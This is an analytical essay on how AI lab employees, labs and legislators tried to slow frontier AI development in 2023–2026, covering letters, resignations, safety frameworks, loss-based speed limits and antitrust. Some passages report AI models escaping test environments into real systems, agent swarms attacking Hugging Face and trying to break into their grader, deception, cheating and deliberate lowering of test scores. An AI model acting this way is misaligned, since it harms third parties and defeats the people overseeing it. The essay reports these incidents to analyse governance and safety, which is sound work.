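The most effective joint action by AI employees so far was the campaign to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive of OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed him, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned in less than a week, with a mostly new board.

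Nearly everything that usually discourages employees from acting together favoured OpenAI's staff when they sought Altman's return. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so they could leave without losing their livelihoods. OpenAI could have replaced a single employee, but not 700. The crisis also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares, so most of them had a financial reason to want Altman back. By contrast, an employee who asks her lab to slow down may be asking for something that lowers the lab's value and that of her shares.

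The board had a duty to put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' returns, so the employees defeated the one body inside the company that could have restrained it for the public's sake. It is much harder to know whether this made OpenAI less careful. The directors never publicly attributed Altman's dismissal to a dispute over safety, and Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced him, said the board had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. Still, a lab's staff can solve their own collective action problem and use their combined power to strengthen the lab against outside restraint, as the well-organised armies did in the formal models.

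### Thirteen people ask for the right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, several of whom signed anonymously, published a letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, since they mostly protect people who report a crime or other violation, and the dangers the signatories feared were not yet illegal. The letter asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them, to set up anonymous ways to raise concerns, and to tolerate public disclosure when internal channels failed.

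Thirteen people signed this letter, compared with more than 700 for the one seven months earlier. That difference fits the numerical example, though the two letters differed in many other ways. OpenAI's best-known concession, its retreat over departing employees' equity, had already come in May, so the letter did not cause it. The letter may have influenced legislation. In 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect employees who report serious dangers even if nobody has broken a law. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, his office justified the bill by saying that severance and nondisclosure agreements deter employees from talking to the government. The 13 signatories had made a similar complaint.

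### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026 a much larger group of employees from different companies acted together. *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,171 signatories who work at frontier AI companies. Press counts differ because people were still signing. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) appeared on 28 July, and *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) appeared a day later.

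The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They wanted the option to buy time to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, nor did they set a capability level at which that should happen or promise to stop work themselves.

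The signatories went to a government because every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. An employee can't bind her lab, a lab can't bind its rivals, and the United States can't bind China, so they asked for an effort that would eventually cover all of them. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, called an effort with US support "existential" for the liberties of the free world, so supporters of pacing can evidently still care a lot about which country leads it.

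John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate. He also wanted the labs to start designing such methods before the government got involved.

Many of the signatories ran the companies whose race they described. They included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Of the first 20 people listed, eight work for Anthropic, four for Google or Google DeepMind, four for OpenAI or its foundation, three for Meta and one for Thinking Machines.

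An engineer whose boss has signed can sign without much fear, which probably explains part of the jump from 13 names to more than a thousand. But the lower risk also makes each signature weaker evidence of what that person would give up. Nobody asked the 1,171 signatories whether they would decline to work on automated research if an agreed warning sign appeared, which would be a better test.

None of those 20 people works for a Chinese lab or for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but he changed his position on 12 September, when the heads of four leading labs endorsed a slower pace. Since pacing fails if even one frontier lab carries on, a few dozen signatures from a missing lab might help more than several hundred additional ones from Anthropic.

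### A resignation in September

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon had joined Anthropic only four months earlier. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026), he said that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from exaggerating the power of the company's products. He still owned equity in OpenAI. Leaving before his Anthropic equity vested made his warning more credible than a signature that required no sacrifice.

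He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China sometimes helped to justify pushing ahead. Because his complaint was about the incentives created by competition between companies and between states, rather than about misconduct, an ordinary internal investigation could have done little with it.

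Two current employees backed Coxon in public. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, said that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Samuel Marks wrote that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years. Anthropic's leaders had already signed the July statement, so the two may have felt free to say this even if Coxon had not spoken first.

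Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that earlier, similar warnings had much less effect. In February another Anthropic researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had resigned with a letter about a world "in peril". Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* describes the letter as cryptic, and Sharma's worries extended to bioterrorism and other crises. Coxon's message was simpler, and it came after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and got into real computer systems.

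### What Congress did, and what it was already doing

*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) described growing alarm after the resignation. Rozen had earlier reported that the reaction in Congress was broader than after previous warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, with Democrats leading and a smaller number of Republicans joining them. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) counted dozens of members who called for urgent action. Their ideas ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. But a senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

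The bill with the best prospects came from Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz and John Thune, both Republicans. The draft would require companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cited Semafor's reporting when it wrote that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. But the Semafor report, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), described a bill already under way and lawmakers whom the warnings had "jolted awake". According to Rozen, Thune had already spoken in July of long-running work on the legislation, so Coxon may have sped the bill up but can't have started it.

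The escaped models could instead explain much of the rest. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) had written to Anthropic about these incidents on 10 August, and complained on 2 September that the company's answers were insufficient. A week after Coxon's post, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote a letter pressing for a vote on their existing bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes a passage of the letter that cites rogue AI agents as the reason. The next day, a coalition of campaign groups cited both the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" in a letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026).

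Coxon's most plausible effect was on how many lawmakers paid attention, and how soon. He seems to have influenced Congress more in a week than the 1,171 signatories had in six weeks. One reason may be that he gave something up and they didn't, but more was also publicly known about the escaped models when he spoke, which could explain some of the difference.

The attention did not lead to a law that autumn. House leaders planned no action before a six-week recess. Senate talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said the committee could not vote on a bill until after the election. Local politicians moved faster. The New York City Council was considering its own package of AI bills, and Jacob Coxon was due to testify there on 5 October alongside representatives of AI companies, according to *Ex-Anthropic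 researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026).

By early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills on frontier AI, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Too much else had happened in the three months since the resignation to credit the bills to one employee.

Employees have most clearly influenced decisions their employer could make alone, such as dropping a contract, bringing back a chief executive or changing the terms on which people leave. There is much less evidence that they have helped slow AI development, which also depends on rivals and foreign governments.

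### Does hiring spread good practice?

Amodei thinks employees can also influence rival labs through their choice of employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. He calls the wider process a "Race to the Top", in which competition for talent, and sometimes for customers or press coverage, pushes labs to copy each other's safety practices.

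The mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce. A lab that loses five of them over a missing safety practice may find it cheaper to adopt the practice than to offer higher pay. The mechanism also doesn't require labs to trust one another, and many agreements fail for lack of that trust.

But Amodei offers no data and doesn't name any practice or any company that copied one. He hears mainly from the candidates who chose Anthropic, and he has an incentive to believe that his company improves the others. A company can also become "interested" in a practice without adopting it. A fair test would check whether rivals were quicker to adopt the practices that recruits mentioned than similar practices that recruits didn't mention.

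Anthropic seems to attract people. Its founders came from OpenAI, and the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after criticising OpenAI's safety culture.

Other moves fit the theory less well. Schulman also left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, but he moved to Thinking Machines after only about six months. Shengjia Zhao went from OpenAI to Meta in 2025, when Meta was offering some researchers enormous sums. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, the route Amodei describes, and then left the industry because he thought both were racing. Labs don't have to compete for the most worried people if those people leave the industry altogether.

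When employees who care about safety strongly prefer to work at careful labs, other labs can become less careful. Suppose two labs each have 30 employees who press for outside testing, and each lab keeps testing as long as at least 25 employees press for it. If ten of them move from the second lab to the first, the first has 40 and the second has 20, so the second stops testing even though the total number of employees pressing for it hasn't changed. Amodei's account holds only if concern about attracting the next ten recruits strengthens the second lab's safety practices more than losing ten critics weakens them.

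Amodei also concedes that the Race to the Top works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A researcher who joins Anthropic for its safety practices may therefore help spread those practices but also help reduce the time available for using them.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower protection makes speaking alone less risky, so the employee in the earlier example could speak while less sure that others would join her. The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. Private-sector protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that they generally don't cover warnings about AI. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen that a model would escape during a test and had warned a government body, it is unclear whether the law would have protected her.

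| Law or bill | Status | Who can report | Which dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal law | Federal employees | "Substantial and specific" dangers to the public |
| SB 53 | California law | Mainly staff who handle serious safety risks | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, still pending in August 2026 | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | "Substantial and specific" dangers to the public |

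Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's law narrowed the group of people it protects. At the federal level, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons tried in June 2026 to attach protections like those in Grassley's bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), a House discussion draft from the same month, also has a section against retaliation.

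Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support Grassley's bill but list several gaps. The bill covers reports to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress, but not to the public, so it would not have protected a post like Coxon's. It leaves out people who test a lab's models but work for a separate organisation, possibly including embedded evaluators. It doesn't stop a company from retaliating through an employee's visa. An employee who reports a danger must also show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it, so almost any response could give the company a defence.

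Another gap in the bill is that it promises twice the lost pay but does not mention equity. Suppose a lab fires a researcher who earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million of unvested equity, and she wins her case after six months. Her double back pay would be $300,000. She could ask for the equity as part of her other damages, but Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as unsettled. The most senior people, who often know the most about a lab's plans, would have the most to lose.

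Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and gave a reason she disputes. Under Grassley's bill, an employee would only have to show that her warning contributed to the company's decision. Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume retaliation if a company acts against an employee within 90 days of her warning, unless the company can show otherwise.

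All of these rules protect people who speak out, but the bill doesn't protect employees who refuse to do the work. Gitau and colleagues want to extend it to employees who refuse orders they reasonably believe are illegal. But building software that lets AI models run their own training experiments is legal. Even with that amendment, an engineer who thought such software was unsafe could report the danger to Congress and still lose her job for refusing to build it.

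## Agreements between AI labs

An engineer who refuses a dangerous task has to consider that a colleague will do it instead, and labs have the same worry about each other. Several labs address this worry in their safety frameworks, the published policies in which a lab names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. A framework is a public promise that no rival signs, but some include a clause on what the lab may do if a rival goes ahead without safeguards, which makes them a loose kind of conditional commitment.

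### Promises that depend on rivals

In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not add meaningfully to the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser. The company treats some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good if only one lab adopts them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on what other labs do.

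Anthropic used to promise more. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would hold back a model, and pause training if necessary, until it had the safeguards that the model's capabilities required. Even then, a footnote allowed it to lower those safeguards if another lab was about to reach the same capabilities without them. Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, turned this exception into a central part of the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, examined the new version in detail. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, what Anthropic promises now depends on where it stands in the race:

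| Anthropic's position | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clearly in the lead | To make a strong argument that it has the risks under control |
| Facing strong rivals with strong safeguards | To at least match those safeguards |
| Facing a strong rival with weaker safeguards, and without a clear lead | Nothing specific |

Mowshowitz thinks the last case is the most likely, and presumes Anthropic would then proceed. Anthropic's stated reason is that if a careful developer paused while others moved ahead with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic itself decides whether its argument is strong, that it can rewrite the policy at any time, and that it no longer promises to keep itself physically able to pause. He agrees with *Time* magazine's description of the change as dropping the company's flagship safety pledge.

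The new version has some merit. A promise is no reassurance if the lab would break it under pressure. Anthropic now lists what it will do alone separately from what it thinks every lab should have to do. If rivals' behaviour plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve it.

Clauses like OpenAI's can sustain restraint by making cheating less profitable. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a lab earned 3 from joint restraint, 4 from racing alone and 2 if both raced. Suppose these are monthly payoffs and each month has a one-in-twelve chance of being the last. Two labs that hold back can expect a total of 36 each. A lab that starts racing gets 4 a month until its rival notices and responds, and 2 a month after that. If the response takes one month, it can expect only 26. If the response takes eight months, it can expect slightly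 more than 36, so the threat of a response no longer deters it from racing.

The same clauses can weaken restraint, because they don't specify which rivals' behaviour counts. If a careful lab has five competitors, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing an unsafe model this year, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Every lab with such a clause may then lower its safeguards, including labs that would otherwise have kept matching each other's restraint.

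Labs can also weaken their safeguards by mistake. Suppose two labs each try to match the other's safeguards but underestimate them by 10%, perhaps because a lab knows its own precautions best. If both start at a level of 10, the first drops to 9, the second responds with 8.1, and after seven such adjustments the level is below 5, although neither lab wanted to cut anything. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above a careless rival's slows this decline only if OpenAI can tell how careful the rival is.

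Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and it publishes technical guidance. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), for instance, describes how a lab could simulate a biological attack by asking novices to work through the main steps with and without a model's help. Shared methods like this make it easier for a lab to tell whether a rival's safeguards are comparable to its own, but they don't limit how fast any member develops AI.

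### 12 September 2026

By Berkowitz's timeline, which uses Eastern time, the heads of four labs came out for such a limit within nine hours. At 10 a.m. on Saturday 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and had tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

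He had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous AI from the weak models of that time. Current models show deception and cheating, so he thought an extra year or two would now be useful.

That morning Elon Musk quoted the essay on X and wrote "Dario is right." Early that afternoon Sam Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also said in an interview published that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. That evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct but said the details needed working through. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning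 an attempt to get rules that favour the companies being regulated.

The day's posts helped even without a contract. Each of the four had now told the other three in public that he wanted a slower pace, and in an assurance game that can be most of what is missing for cooperation. But none of them named a speed, a date or a level of capability at which to stop, so a lab could agree with everything in the posts without changing what it did. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" training or technical progress.

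The one concrete promise was Anthropic's commitment to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, whatever other labs did. This was the first step in a three-step plan whose later steps need other companies and governments. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman called embedding evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

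### From statements to delays

Besides the voluntary accord at the White House later that month, the clearest act of restraint since then has been Anthropic's delay of its next frontier model. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining the model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment, which means making models behave as intended. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

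Anthropic gave up something by delaying pretraining without a promise from any rival, but how much is less clear. The delay doesn't cover the rest of its research, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out. Even if everything had stopped for six weeks, a lab moving at twice its old speed would still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks, instead of 104.

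According to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026), Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period before a new model may help build later ones, and wants other labs to adopt it. The faster development gets, the larger the proportional delay from this rule. If each generation of models has to wait for help from the one before, the rule would lengthen a 70-day generation to 84 days, an increase of a fifth. If AI eventually cut the time per generation to 14 days, the rule would double it. The waiting period is a short version of the research lag in Gan's model, which lowered the risk when one country developed AI alone and raised it when a second country was racing.

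Measurements published by early December suggest that AI development has sped up rather than slowed. On 22 November OpenAI released figures for its models' *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate but takes under eight months at the new one.

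That change of speed began well before September, so we can't tell from it whether the promises had any effect. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects that the bend in the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

Anthropic's own figures cover a later period. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November, the last markedly more capable than anything the company was selling. Anthropic was therefore still developing more capable models two months after its chief executive called for a slower pace, though much of the work on the November model may date from before his essay. The effect of the delay can't appear before 2027.

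### An evaluator inside Anthropic

A lab that slows down wants to know that its rivals have slowed down too, but outsiders cannot see this when the best models are unreleased. One way to check is embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a lab. The fullest test of this so far comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

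In a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

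The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

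Anthropic gave a good reason for withholding the data. Data on how fast a lab is moving also reveal its methods, which could help a rival catch up sooner. In Gan's two-country model, that kind of diffusion shortened the time available for a pause. A lab that published everything to prove its restraint would help the competitors least inclined to show the same restraint.

The arrangement still revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR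 calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

Such a small difference matters because Anthropic's policy calls for extra precautions once AI can compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's earlier warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, went further and argued that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" mark (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

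METR had much less information in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report with only limited private material. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, as it thought the report did not support its own conclusion. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". An outsider with documents can catch such errors. Finding the doubts that Anthropic had left out of the public report required access to the private one.

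For an agreement between labs, the deletions may matter less than they seem to, because a rival needs only a believable yes or no on whether Anthropic has kept its word, not Anthropic's training data. In the earlier assurance game, a lab held back only if it was more than 75% sure that its rival would too. Suppose it starts at 70%, and an evaluator who never makes false accusations reports that the rival is complying. If the evaluator would catch 60% of breaches, the lab's confidence rises to 85% and it holds back. If the evaluator sees so little that it would catch only 20%, the lab's confidence rises to just over 74% and it races.

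Labs could reasonably let an evaluator see nearly everything and publish very little, much as American nuclear operators got franker inspections once the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) stopped circulating its written reports. Everybody would then have to trust the evaluator. If it worked at several labs, its employees would also know those labs' secrets, and an employee who joined a rival lab could be very valuable to it. METR could measure Anthropic's speed, but no agreement yet set a limit on it.

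### A speed limit based on loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the loss figures of 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a first step towards such an agreement, conceding that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to the present method of monitoring, which relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

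The measure works as follows. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, *p*₂ to the second and so on, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0. A loss of 0.9 means the model gives the correct token a probability of about 41%, as a geometric average, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50%. "Perplexity" is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so it contains the same information. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss on OpenAI's test data falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know which ones.

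Anthropic replied twelve days later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the proposal and published the company's own loss curve "in kind". A month earlier, Anthropic had deleted most of METR's best evidence to protect such secrets. It may have published the curve partly because OpenAI had gone first. Each lab loses less by showing its figures if the other does too, so the exchange was a small conditional bargain that nobody had to enforce.

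Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, sees three drawbacks in loss as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that loss ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and gets rewards for good results. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

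| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The three models at 0.90 are 22 points apart. With a limit of 0.89, OpenAI could have built o3 but not the weaker GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is a sign that a model is capable, but a model with a fairly high loss may be capable too.

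His next objection, as summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a lab could cheat by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to any token containing Z. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test makes the loss infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to find, and it might not even be clear whether a new training method counted as cheating.

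Kaplan also worries that if labs are not allowed to improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong aims. This shift would be leakage within a single company. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

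Comparing labs is also difficult because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two equally good models read the same phrase, and the log probabilities of its tokens add up to −1.8 for both. A model that splits the phrase into two tokens has a loss of 0.9 per token, and one that splits it into three has a loss of 0.6. The same limit on loss per token would stop the lab whose model uses three tokens long before the other. It seems the labs could fix this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test for all of them.

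Kaplan would still track loss but add three other measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the numbers. His criticisms of loss look right, and OpenAI's history supports them, since its pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while its products became far more capable. But they are arguments against using loss alone. If a lab had been required to stay under limits on both loss and capability scores, the loss limit would have caught GPT-4.5 and the capability limit would have caught o3. However, a lab, or a model that knows it is being tested, can deliberately lower its capability scores.

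A limit on computing power would be easier for outsiders to check, but it might miss the most capable models altogether. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

Larsen and colleagues think a loss limit would be worth having even as it stands. Their main concern is what they call overhang. During a six-month freeze, researchers would keep discovering better methods without using them in a large training run. Those discoveries could produce a sudden jump when the freeze ended or if one lab broke it, and a thief could use them in the meantime. They argue that the jump would make a freeze harmful only if it outweighed the months gained, and they would prefer to restrict the search for better methods too. They also note that Pachocki did not say who would judge whether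 a lab had crossed a limit.

Meanwhile, the labs have published the measurements but haven't agreed on the limits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams without an agreement to protect were less careful when they knew how close their rivals were. OpenAI and Anthropic can now each see that the other is speeding up. If they don't reach an agreement fairly soon, this exchange of information could make the race worse.

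### Antitrust law

A lawsuit followed within nine days of the statements of 12 September. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers.

This is broadly an ordinary cartel case. American law forbids competitors to agree on restraining trade, and an agreement to improve a product more slowly can hurt customers as much as an agreement to raise its price. The plaintiffs must show that the companies made an agreement. Companies don't break the law merely by behaving alike, and it is not clear that four executives agreed on anything by publicly praising the same essay. Defendants in such cases usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss them on these grounds. That can take many months, so the court is unlikely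 to decide quickly what labs may agree to.

Safety might not excuse an agreement between labs under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied, in effect, that a group of competitors may not decide that competition is bad for the public. AI labs that agreed on a slower pace would be making an argument very similar to the engineers'.

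A lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. If ten million subscribers each paid $20 a month, and a court found that the service was worth 10% less for six months than it would otherwise have been, their loss would be $120 million. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so the labs would owe $360 million. Companies of this size could pay that, but their lawyers may still advise them not to discuss the pace of development with a competitor at all.

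Anthropic can delay a model or admit evaluators on its own without much legal risk. Offering to slow down if OpenAI does is riskier, because the offer becomes an agreement if OpenAI accepts it. Yet the formal models suggest that labs need such conditional promises. Antitrust law, which is meant to protect consumers from companies, therefore blocks the most promising way out of the labs' collective action problem. Kaplan describes the loss limits as something labs could adopt "individually", which is legally safer but less effective according to game theory.

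The labs' leaders disagree about how much antitrust law matters. Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because present law lets labs share test methods and warn each other about attacks, and only a common limit on how fast they develop AI looks like a cartel.

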